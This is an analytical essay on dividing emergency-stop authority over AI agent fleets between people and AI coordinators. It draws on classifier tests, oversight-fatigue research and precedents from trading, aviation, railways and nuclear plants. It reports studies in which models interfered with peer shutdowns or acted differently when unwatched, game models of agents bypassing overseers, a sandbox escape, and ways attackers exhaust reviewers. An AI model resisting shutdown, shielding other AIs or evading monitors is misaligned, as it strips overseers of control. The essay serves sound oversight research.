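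The reviews Lee describes also happen before the work takes effect. A manager can stop a factory from being built by rejecting its blueprint, but review in advance can't stop an agent that later goes wrong while defending a computer network or trading shares. Speed is much of the reason for using an agent in those jobs. Lee's argument about the slow pace of construction doesn't apply to them, or to an interceptor that reaches its target in 15 seconds.

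One of Lee's readers replied that a sandbox works only if the agent can't break out of it. OpenAI's agents broke out of one in July 2026. Sandboxes can still help, but an operator can't assume that *d* is close to zero just because it has one. Bengio and colleagues say only that organisations "might" be forced to cut back on human checks. Lee gives good reasons to expect some high-stakes industries to resist this pressure, but much weaker reasons to expect the same of businesses that compete on response time.

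### Do customers, insurers and courts reward human control?

If they do, human-only correction brings in revenue as well as adding costs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) analyses a quantity much like *s*, the degree to which unverified risk affects a company's profits. As that quantity approaches zero, spending on verification falls to the minimum feasible level. Insurance requirements, legal enforcement, mandatory disclosure and reputational penalties increase that spending, but a company can spend the money on AI checkers as easily as on people.

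Liability rewards human control only as long as people prevent more harm than AI would. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) argues that if AI tools outperform human specialists, company directors could probably meet their duties without adding human checks. It calls the erosion of oversight "just a matter of time" if AI also becomes better than people at monitoring. A court that judged companies only by their accidents might even penalise one that relied on slower humans to correct its AI agents.

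The available cases mostly fit this view. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling gives companies a reason to avoid errors, but it doesn't reward them for having a person in charge.

Driverless taxis are a higher-stakes example. In October 2023, one of Cruise's cars in San Francisco struck a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because the company had not been open about the dragging, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, later stopped funding the service. The accident harmed Cruise's business far more than compensation alone would have. But its competitor Waymo kept expanding a service with no driver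 in the car, so too few passengers rejected driverless travel altogether to prevent Waymo's growth.

Insurers have similar reasons to care about results. A 2024 study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re found that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Waymo had an interest in the outcome, and driving differs from stopping other agents. But an insurer that based premiums on claims records like these would charge more for human control. Some insurers have instead moved to exclude AI risks from ordinary policies. That makes a company with enough assets bear more of its own losses, which raises *s*, but it favours people over a coordinator only if the exclusion distinguishes between the two.

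Business customers may care more about control than taxi passengers do, because they are responsible for what their agents do. Anthropic switched enterprise customers to auto mode later than other customers, which suggests that it expected them to value manual approval. Askell and colleagues note that customers can't easily judge the safety of complex AI systems, and finding out who can stop a supplier's agents is probably even harder. Customers can't pay extra for human control if they have no way to verify it.

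The Pentagon, a very large customer, pushed in the other direction in its contract dispute with Anthropic. The dispute was about more than who may stop an agent, but suppliers watching it would have learned that insisting on human control can lose them business.

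## Are AI coordinators better than people at stopping other agents?

Courts and insurers that judge an operator by its results will favour whichever corrector prevents more harm. To stop a faulty agent, a corrector has to notice that something is wrong and then act on it. AI systems have been much better than people at noticing faults, though most of the evidence comes from coding agents. It is less clear that they will act on what they notice, because in several experiments AI models interfered with the shutdown of another AI.

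### Who notices a dangerous command?

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic compared its classifier with people. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The classifier judged the same commands.

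The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two blocked, which is enough to calculate the rest of the table.

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. If either a tester or the classifier could have blocked a command, together they would have stopped 943, six more than the classifier alone. An operator that lets a coordinator halt agents and keeps people as a backup may therefore get much less protection from those people than it expects.

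The testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. In the fleet of 1,200 agents, each of the 14 people on duty would handle about 11 cases an hour and reach 50 within five hours. They spend 4 minutes on each case, so they may not tire in the same way as someone clicking through prompts, but their shifts are long enough for fatigue to matter.

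Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, from accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. An AI model graded how severe any harm was, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A score of 7 represents damage such as deleting rows from a production database. Harm that scored 7 or higher and that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Auto mode had a lower rate of such unrequested harm at every severity level Anthropic tested.

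### How far do these results go?

Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it gains if customers trust auto mode. Anthropic's testers also had no project of their own to protect. An engineer responsible for her company's billing records might read a deletion command more carefully than someone paid to complete a coding exercise.

The comparison of real sessions avoids that problem, but users chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval for the most dangerous work, as Chad Kunsman does at Gusto. Manual sessions could therefore contain more serious harm even if people were better at correcting agents.

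The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose the pipeline flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions (invented figures). Flagged sessions with serious harm would then make up 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, so auto mode would look slightly worse. Anthropic doesn't report how often the pipeline flagged each kind of session.

Neither comparison measures false halts. The vendor inserted only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a block by the classifier. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks, but it doesn't report how many blocks were mistaken. The experiment therefore gives a value for only one of the terms in the condition for when delegation is worthwhile: *m*, the coordinator's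 extra misses, but not *f*, its extra false halts. The value of *m* is about −75 percentage points, so false halts would have to be very common or very harmful for people to be the better choice on this task.

The task was also easier than supervising a fleet, because a clearly dangerous command is visible in a single line of text. A coordinator watching 1,200 agents may have to recognise harm that builds up through many harmless-looking steps, or decide whether unusual network traffic is part of the job. The experiment doesn't show whether the classifier would keep its lead on these harder tasks.

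Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and shared some of those that succeeded. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks Anthropic hadn't seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic cautions that these attacks are more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so 7% isn't the miss rate in ordinary use.

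Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, and only 0.09% succeeded on average without it. Because the test is mainly good evidence of how well those models resist such attacks, it provides little evidence of what the classifier adds.

### Did the people fail, or did the work fail them?

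Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the design of AI agents wears down the people who oversee them. They don't discuss Anthropic's experiment, but if they are right, the testers' 13.6% shows how well people do in a badly designed job rather than the limit of human ability.

The argument starts from the demands on a person using an agent, who has to pursue their own goal while judging each action, following a changing plan and foreseeing what might go wrong. The agent also produces text faster than anyone can read it. People cope by taking shortcuts. Experienced developers, for instance, treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passed its tests.

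The damage can also last longer than a shift. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": as a machine does more, its operators get less practice and are less prepared when they have to take over. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people who relied on AI became worse at analysis and at spotting abnormalities. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI tools, quotes one user as saying "my coding skills are getting rusty". Another gave a competitive reason for relying on AI: "we will be behind, because others are using AI tools".

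People may not notice that they are paying less attention. Some participants in *Looks Fine to Me* recognised it only afterwards, and no single behaviour reliably distinguished good oversight from bad. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that oversight can be overloaded long before any failure gets through. An operator that has had no accidents may therefore think its supervisors are doing well even though they have stopped checking.

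Mitchell and colleagues also describe how tired overseers could make agents harder to oversee. Developers often train agents on people's approval. If a tired person approves whatever sounds confident, training will favour agents that write confident, simplified summaries, which the next tired person is more likely to approve. They present this loop as a possibility, and most of their evidence is about its separate parts.

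Attackers could exploit the same weakness. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks that exhaust reviewers with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries.

Sending people more cases can then make a system less safe, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues from a model of reviewers who get tired. For a rough example using the testers' results, suppose agents take 400 actions a day that might need review, and software can pick out 20 that include 90% of the dangerous ones. A fresh reviewer who catches 17% of the dangerous actions among those 20 stops about 15% of all the dangerous actions. If the same person reviews all 400, and catches 17% of the dangerous ones in the first 50 and 5% afterwards, they stop only about 6.5%. Reviewing only the software's selection more than doubles the number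 of dangerous actions the person catches, even though a tenth of them are never reviewed.

Both figures are poor, so choosing cases well isn't enough. Mitchell and colleagues propose breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and reviewers who don't benefit from approving the work. They also propose planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, much as Anthropic's vendor did. An operator could use such tests to measure how well its own supervisors perform, and to move people to other work when they start missing errors.

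These measures cost money, which is a problem for an operator whose rivals have delegated. If breaks and practice took up a quarter of each supervisor's time, the example fleet would need about 78 full-time staff instead of 59 to keep 14 on duty. At $100,000 per person, the extra staff would cost about $2 million a year. Mitchell and colleagues show that people could probably do better than the testers did, but don't say by how much. To match the classifier, people would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did.

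Even rested supervisors would still have some of this difficulty. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, studied a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on research tasks. They argue that a pause button is useless to someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to press it. They also think highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent and failures are harder to notice.

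### Will an AI system stop another AI system?

A coordinator that recognises a fault must still stop the agent. Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested whether AI models would carry out tasks that led to another model's shutdown. Fortune (2026) reports that the study is a working paper, and *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes its design and results.

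The researchers invented an AI company and gave a model a routine job there, such as evaluating another model's performance or managing the server files that contained it. Doing the job faithfully would get the other model shut down. The instructions neither asked the first model to prevent this nor stressed the importance of finishing a task. The first model learned about the other model, its "peer", from documents it found while working.

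All seven models in the study showed some degree of peer preservation, meaning that they protected their peers. Gemini 3 Flash interfered with shutdown in 99.7% of trials when the documents described a good working relationship with the peer. Gemini 3 Pro reached 97% on another measure of interference. The models also protected peers they had a bad relationship with, though less strongly.

In some cases, a model did its job properly when it believed people were watching but interfered with the shutdown when it believed they weren't. An operator that tests a coordinator openly could therefore get a reassuring result that doesn't hold later. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually refused the task openly and argued that the shutdown was unethical. An operator can't rely on such a coordinator to stop an agent either, but it at least knows to give the task to someone else.

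Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that her team doesn't know why the models did this. The explanations it considered include role-playing, imitation of patterns in the training data, overly broad application of safety training about avoiding harm, and a real motive to preserve other models. The cause matters to operators because it affects the remedy. If a model is applying a rule against harm too broadly, developers could teach it that stopping an agent is harmless. Behaviour that comes from acting out a familiar story about AI might disappear in more ordinary settings.

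A smaller experiment suggests that the choice of model makes a large difference. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* tested four models and found that some overrode the shutdown decision, some refused on principle and some complied fully. The presence of a peer also made the models more protective of themselves. GPT-4o resisted its own shutdown in 1% of trials without a peer and 43% with one, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in 2% and 83%.

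Amelie Knecht, Ulysse Schaller, Christopher Summerfield and Thilo Hagendorff published the broadest test, a study of 17 models, in September 2026. In runs with several agents, the models interfered with another agent's shutdown 38.3% of the time, compared with 8.4% in control experiments, according to Financial Express. The agents had no unfinished work to protect, because their only task was to explore their surroundings, according to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026).

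The researchers then varied the conditions:

| Change in conditions | Effect on interference |
|---|---|
| More agents present | Increased |
| Shutdown harder to reverse | Increased |
| Explicit instruction not to interfere | Decreased, but not to zero |
| Agent facing shutdown was unfamiliar | Decreased |
| Shutdown presented as routine | Decreased considerably |
| Agents had an unrelated task | Almost disappeared |
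| The task itself triggered the shutdown | Increased again |

The last two rows matter most for coordinators. Agents busy with other work seem not to interfere with shutdowns, which is reassuring for most of a fleet. But stopping agents is part of a coordinator's job, so its situation is closer to the condition in which interference returned.

Other conditions could work in an operator's favour. A coordinator in a large fleet would halt agents many times a day, usually temporarily, so shutdown would be routine and usually reversible. The operator could also keep the coordinator separate from the agents it watches, so that they are unfamiliar to it. These results give the most reason to keep a person in charge when stopping an agent means permanently deleting it.

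### What can an artificial setting show?

These experiments show that current models can interfere with another AI's shutdown without being told to, and they help identify what makes this more likely. An operator can't use them to predict how often its own coordinator would interfere, because the researchers chose situations in which the behaviour might appear, and a model may act differently if it suspects a test. Financial Express also stresses that the 17-model study doesn't show that a real AI system could defeat a properly designed shutdown mechanism.

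Earlier research gives a reason for caution. According to Kahn, a Google DeepMind team found that models tried to prevent their own shutdown largely because prompts stressed the importance of achieving a goal. Without such language, which companies almost never use in their prompts, the risk fell to almost nothing. The Berkeley and Santa Cruz researchers left such language out and still found interference. They also repeated some scenarios with software that companies use to build real agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently interfered there too. This setting is more realistic, although the company and the threatened model were still invented.

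Results like these are compatible with the classifier's good record, because the classifier judges single actions and doesn't work alongside the agent or decide whether it should continue to exist. An operator might therefore get better results from a narrow coordinator that sees little besides the action it is judging, though it would be worse at spotting harm that develops over many steps.

A rough calculation shows how much a coordinator's willingness to act matters. Suppose it detects 89% of dangerous behaviour, as the classifier did, but fails to act on 38.3% of what it detects. It would still stop about 55% of dangerous behaviour, four times the testers' rate. It would do worse than the testers only if it failed to act on more than about 85% of what it detects. At a 99.7% failure rate, it would stop about 0.3%. These figures come from unrelated experiments, so they don't predict how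 any real coordinator would perform, but they show that an operator needs to know how often its coordinator acts on the faults it detects, as well as how many it detects.

### When do willing agents become an unwilling group?

Agents that accept correction are easier to stop, but a group of agents may not accept it even if each member would accept it alone. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows how this can happen even if the agents have no loyalty to each other.

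The starting point is a 2017 model with one agent and one human. The agent can act at once, wait for the human's decision, or switch itself off. If the action goes ahead, both receive its value, which may be negative. Otherwise, both receive 0. The human knows the true value but sometimes makes mistakes, while the agent has only an estimate. Waiting is useful to the agent because the human will probably block a harmful action, but the human may also block a good one.

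If the agent's uncertainty follows a bell curve, it prefers to wait when:

size of the expected value ≤ (uncertainty)² ÷ (2 × human error)

Uncertainty here is the standard deviation of the agent's estimate, and human error is a number that rises as the human's choices become more random. With both set at 1, the agent waits if the value it expects is between −0.5 and 0.5. It acts without asking if the expected value is higher, and switches itself off if it is lower.

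Suppose a company has two agents, each in charge of one advertising campaign, and a marketing manager who can stop either. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48. Either agent alone would wait, because it expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the total value is 40% of the first campaign's value plus 60% of the second's. The table shows what each agent expects, with agent 1 first.

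| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If both wait, agent 1 can raise its expected value from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching without permission. Agent 2 then prefers to launch as well, because that gives it 0.10 instead of 0.03. Launching is still better for agent 1, which would get −0.18 by waiting instead of −0.10. Both agents therefore bypass the manager, even though both expect to do worse than if both had waited. Agent 1 launches because, if it waited, the manager could choose to run only the other campaign, which agent 1 expects to lose money.

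The problem doesn't arise if the combined value of the agents' actions is just the sum of their separate values. What one agent does then doesn't affect what the other gains by waiting, and Agrawal and colleagues prove that agents that accept correction individually also accept it as a group, however many there are. But even a small interaction between the actions can make an agent stop accepting correction. An agent that values its action at 0.4 will wait, but if the two actions together are worth an extra 0.15, its action is worth 0.55 when the other agent acts, and it no longer waits.

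Coding agents that delete separate sets of test files come close to the additive case, but agents that edit the same program, share a budget or bid in the same market do not. An operator could reduce the danger by dividing work so that agents affect each other's results as little as possible.

Rival operators face a version of the same problem. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues imagine two countries whose AI systems detect a threat to undersea cables. If both systems wait for human approval, each country gets a payoff of 6, and if both act without it, each gets 3. If only one acts, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each system therefore does best by matching what the other does, and waiting is the better choice only if the chance that the other will wait is above one in three. A system that accepts correction in every test at home might still bypass its commanders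 in a crisis if it thinks the foreign system will probably act.

Whether an AI coordinator would help depends on the kind of errors it makes. The model describes a human overseer, but its formula depends only on how random the overseer's choices are. If agents knew that a coordinator's choices were less random than a person's, they would be more willing to wait. In the advertising example, reducing the error from 1 to 0.4 would make each agent prefer to wait even if it expected the other to launch. But the model assumes that the overseer knows the true value of every action, so it doesn't cover a coordinator that shares its agents' false beliefs and consistently approves the resulting mistakes.

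The model also leaves out much of what happens in a real fleet. Its agents choose at the same time, can't communicate and don't learn from each other. Agrawal and colleagues note that communication could help agents agree to wait, but also help them mislead one another.

### Mistakes that agents and coordinators share

A coordinator built on the same model as its agents may miss the same things they miss. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Models from the same developer or with the same underlying architecture did so substantially more often. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. Using a coordinator from another developer should therefore help, but it may help less as models improve. The study tested answers to questions, not decisions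 to stop agents, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be in a fleet of agents.

A test that reports only a coordinator's average accuracy doesn't show how likely the coordinator is to miss many faulty agents at once. Suppose ten agents develop a fault on the same day, and the coordinator misses 11% of faulty agents on average. If its misses are independent, the chance that it misses all ten is less than one in a billion. If all ten have the same fault and the coordinator either recognises that fault or doesn't, the chance is 11%. It misses an average of 1.1 agents in both cases.

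One very costly mistake can also outweigh hundreds of small ones. Suppose each dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment would have caused $10,000 of damage. The testers' 910 misses would have cost $9.1 million, and the classifier's 116 about $1.2 million. If one of the six commands that only people caught would have caused $10 million of damage instead, the classifier's misses would have cost more than the testers'.

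But the disaster could just as well have been among the 800 commands that only the classifier caught. If severe commands are no harder for the classifier to recognise than others, it is much more likely than people to prevent the disaster. The case for people is strongest if disasters tend to come from the kinds of commands the coordinator misses. Anthropic's production data provides some evidence against this, since auto mode also did better on the most severe harms. It is still a concern because attackers look for what the coordinator misses.

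Tests of ordinary size can't rule out blind spots. If 720 independent test attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, at 95% confidence. To rule out a rate above one in 100,000 at the same confidence, an operator would need about 300,000 test attacks with no successes, and those attacks would have to resemble the ones it will actually face.

People can provide a more independent check, but probably not by reading the same commands as the coordinator. When the testers did that, they added six catches in 1,053. People may add more if they have different information, such as unexpected bills, customer complaints or traffic on a network that the agents don't control. In July 2026, Hugging Face detected the attack by OpenAI's agents while monitoring its own systems.

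## How have other industries divided emergency stopping between people and machines?

Stockbrokers, airlines, railways and nuclear plants settled long ago when a machine may intervene without a person's approval. Their history covers real losses rather than staged tests, and shows what companies did before anyone required them to install emergency stops.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its order-routing software made millions of unwanted trades in about 45 minutes, which cost the company more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, investigated and published its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying them.

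On 27 July, Knight started installing new code on the eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to market. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still held Power Peg, a program Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight had also moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, so the program would buy or sell indefinitely.

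| Time on 1 August | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:01 a.m. | Knight's systems start emailing staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". They send 97 emails before the market opens, and nobody acts on them. |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens. The eighth server starts filling the same customer orders over and over. Senior staff see a large position building up in one account. |
| The next 45 minutes | Technicians look for the cause while the system keeps trading. They remove the new code from the seven servers that work, which sets off Power Peg on those too. |
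| About 10:15 a.m. | The orders stop. Knight has turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. |

By then Knight held $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. These positions grew by an average of about $148 million a minute. The account holding them had a $2 million limit, which Knight would have passed within a second at that pace, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop an order. Knight's monitoring screen didn't display the limits or sound an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. If an automatic limit had stopped all orders once the positions reached $100 million, the episode would have lasted about 40 seconds and cost roughly $7 million, assuming the same average pace and rate of loss.

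Knight's staff could have disconnected the router at any time. Senior staff saw the problem when the market opened, so slow detection explains only part of the loss. The company had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, and its technicians tried to repair this one while it was still trading. The case supports automatic limits, but a rule to disconnect first and investigate afterwards would also have prevented most of the loss.

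### Who restarts trading?

Since 2011, a US rule had required brokers to have controls that block orders above preset capital limits and orders that look like errors or duplicates. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the company met it. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty against Knight in its first enforcement action under the rule.

Knight knew how to build an automatic stop, because one of its trading groups had software that shut down certain strategies when their losses passed a limit. In October 2011, another desk lost nearly $7.5 million by trading on leftover test data, and Knight fixed that system without asking whether others could fail similarly. Competition gave brokers reason to trade faster, but neither it nor the earlier loss led Knight to build an adequate stop, and at first the law didn't either. Other investors also bore some of the harm. In 37 stocks,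 Knight's trades made up more than half the volume while the price moved by over 10%.

The EU's rules for algorithmic trading, which took effect in 2018, let a system stop automatically but require a person to restart it. Each firm must have a kill function that can cancel all its outstanding orders at once. It must also limit how many times a strategy can run automatically. At the limit, the system shuts off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. If a control blocks an order that the firm still wants to send, risk staff must check the order and a designated person must authorise it.

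US exchanges introduced market-wide trading halts after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 index stops all share trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The two shorter halts don't apply late in the afternoon. After each halt, exchanges reopen on a schedule. Individual shares pause for five minutes after sharp moves, under a rule adopted after the "flash crash" of May 2010, and the exchange that lists the share can extend the pause. EU law requires exchanges to be able to halt trading when prices move sharply, but largely lets them set the thresholds.

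A scheduled restart makes sense for a market because a sharp fall doesn't mean anything is broken. The halt gives people time to think, and a long closure would trap investors who need to sell. During the flash crash, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused the main S&P 500 futures contract for five seconds, and prices steadied when trading resumed. But a 15-minute pause won't fix a faulty order router, so someone has to find out what went wrong before switching it back on.

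### Two opposite orders over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane were on converging paths at the same altitude over southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend. When two aircraft have TCAS, their systems coordinate to tell one crew to climb and the other to descend. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructs the last two minutes.

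| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 128 | A controller in Karlsruhe, alerted by his own system, tries to phone the controller in Zurich who is handling both aircraft. He can't get through. |
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic. |
| 43 | The Zurich controller orders the Tupolev to descend. |
| About 35 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. Both descend. |
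| 29 | The controller repeats his order to the Tupolev. |
| 13 | The Boeing crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller doesn't notice the message. |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster. |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. A pilot in the Tupolev's cockpit had pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb, but the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down.

The controller had authority over both aircraft but was in a poor position to use it. His colleague was resting, a practice managers had tolerated for years, so he was covering two workstations and also guiding a third aircraft. Maintenance work had disabled his main phone lines and, without his knowledge, his visual collision warning. He told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was on their right, when it was approaching from the left.

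The pilots' instructions were also unclear. European training guidance already told crews to follow TCAS over a controller, but BFU found the international rules incomplete and partly contradictory. *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (Albright, 2012) reports that US regulations gave TCAS priority, while those of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) did not address conflicts between TCAS and a controller. Seventeen months before Überlingen, two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying 677 people had nearly collided in almost identical circumstances. Three months after Überlingen, BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS whatever a controller said, and ICAO did so.

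Under the CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, the British version of a European rule, pilots must immediately follow the onboard collision avoidance system's instruction to climb or descend, even against a controller's order, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. According to FlightGlobal, one reason is that a controller's radar updates more slowly and less accurately than the onboard system. Another reason is that the systems on the two aircraft coordinate their instructions, so a pilot who obeys the controller instead may make the same manoeuvre as the other aircraft.

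According to *ACAS Bulletin 22*, a safety notice for pilots and controllers, the crew must follow the controller's orders until TCAS issues an instruction to manoeuvre. A traffic warning alone doesn't change this. Under the CAA's *SERA.3201 General*, the pilot remains responsible for avoiding a collision. A TCAS instruction therefore overrides the controller's orders, but the pilot may refuse it if it is dangerous.

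Crews don't always follow the collision-avoidance system's instructions. Learmount, an aviation journalist, describes a Boeing 767 whose pilot followed a controller's order to climb despite the system's instruction to descend. The plane missed an Airbus by 400 feet vertically and half a kilometre horizontally. In a case from EUROCONTROL (2007), the European air traffic organisation, both crews followed their systems despite conflicting orders and passed 1,080 feet and 1.6 nautical miles apart. Two cases can't show how often the rule works, but they are consistent with the reason for it.

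Not all airlines adopted collision-avoidance systems voluntarily, either. Congress required them on large airliners in 1987, a year after a mid-air collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people.

### Automatic stops on railways and in reactors

Railways once had to solve a version of this problem. In June 1889, a packed excursion train stalled on a hill near Armagh in Ireland. The crew uncoupled the rear carriages, but the brakes on those carriages didn't come on by themselves, and the carriages rolled back into the next train. About 80 people died. Many railway companies had put off fitting automatic brakes, which stop both halves of a train if it comes apart, partly because of the cost. Within three months of the accident, Parliament made them compulsory on passenger trains.

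Railways gave many workers the power to stop a train. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, describes the small explosives that guards, gatekeepers and engine drivers could clip to the track to warn the next train. A driver who set one off had to stop. Under an 1898 rule book, if no other signal followed, the driver had to treat the lack of one as a danger signal too.

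Modern rail systems brake automatically when a train is about to pass a red signal or is going too fast. US investigators recommended them for decades, but Congress did not require them on main lines until 2008, after a collision in Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people. Railroads finished installing them in 2020, five years after the original deadline. People still control whether a stopped train goes on. In Britain, a driver who has passed a red signal must speak to the signaller before moving again.

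Nuclear reactors had automatic stops from the start. One morning in 1942, as Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago prepared to run the first reactor, a safety rod dropped in by itself because somebody had set its trigger too low. The team adjusted the trigger and started again. Nobody had required the designers to include the rod, but they were standing beside the reactor and would have suffered from any accident themselves, which in terms of the two-firm game means that their share of the harm was high.

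In today's nuclear reactors, sensors trigger a shutdown when a measurement such as pressure or power passes a set limit, and operators can also trigger one by hand. US safety standards require a protective action such as a shutdown to run to completion once it has begun, so even operators can't cancel it halfway. Only an operator's deliberate action can then return the system to normal.

A restart decision can still be careless. On 22 February 1983, the automatic shutdown failed at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, but an operator shut the reactor down by hand at almost the same moment, so nobody noticed the failure. The plant restarted with the fault unrepaired. Three days later the automatic shutdown failed again, and operators took up to half a minute to stop the reactor themselves. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then required plants to have a programme for analysing every unplanned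 shutdown and deciding whether it was safe to restart.

### The power to halt and the power to restart

These industries let machines halt things, but they gave machines much less power to prevent a halt or order a restart.

| Setting | What the machine may do | Who decides what happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Trading firm under EU rules | Shut off a strategy that has run too many times | A designated member of staff |
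| US market-wide halt | Stop all share trading | Nobody; trading resumes on a schedule, except after a 20% fall |
| Aircraft on a collision course | Override the controller's order | The pilot, who may refuse a dangerous instruction |
| Railway | Brake the train | The driver and signaller |
| Nuclear reactor | Shut the reactor down | Operators, after a review |

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of letting a machine undo a person's correction. Its flight-control software, MCAS, pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. Pilots could counter it with a switch on the control column, but if the sensor was faulty, the software waited five seconds and pushed the nose down again. To disable it, they had to work out what was wrong and cut power to part of the controls. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Boeing's revised software acts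 only once each time the sensors detect a steep climb.

Regulators also set conditions for the aircraft's return. Perez explains that the US order lifting the ban required each aircraft to undergo specified corrections before it could fly again.

An operator of an agent fleet could adopt the same division:

- The coordinator and authorised people may both stop an agent, and a stop takes priority over an order to continue.
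- Only people may restart a stopped agent, raise the limits that trigger a stop, or turn the stop off.
- Serious cases always reach a person, even if the coordinator considers them settled. These include irreversible damage and any attempt to evade a stop.

If the engineer in the billing-records example halted an agent that the coordinator considered sound, the agent would stay halted until a person restarted it.

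This arrangement avoids the kind of conflict that occurred over Überlingen. Aviation needed a rule for whose order pilots should follow because an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. An agent usually can stop, so the operator can give the stop order priority without deciding whether the person or the coordinator has better judgement.

### False halts and the pressure to automate restarts

The arrangement's main weakness is that it saves very little labour. As long as people decide every restart, the operator of the 1,200 agents still needs about 14 staff on duty. A thorough review like the one Salem's regulator demanded would take longer than 4 minutes. If it took 8 minutes, the fleet's 150 alarms an hour would keep 20 people constantly busy, and the operator would need more than 20 to prevent a growing backlog.

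Most of these reviews would end in a restart. If one alarm in 100 came from a faulty agent, a supervisor would approve 99 restarts for every one they should refuse. They might become less attentive over a shift, as Anthropic's testers did.

If the operator lets software restart the 90% of agents whose work is easy to undo, people receive 15 cases an hour. Two people on duty can handle these with an average wait of about 80 seconds. Having two on duty instead of 14 saves about $5 million a year at the wages assumed earlier. A rival that automates its restarts gets this saving, so competitive pressure would probably weaken people's control over restarts before other parts of the arrangement.

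Market halts suggest a compromise in which some agents restart on a timer and others wait for a person. An agent that can change only copies of test files could restart on a timer, because another mistake would do little harm. An agent with access to payments or live records would wait for a person. But people would have to define the two groups in advance by what the agents can access, because if the coordinator decided which cases were minor, it could in effect restart any agent it chose.

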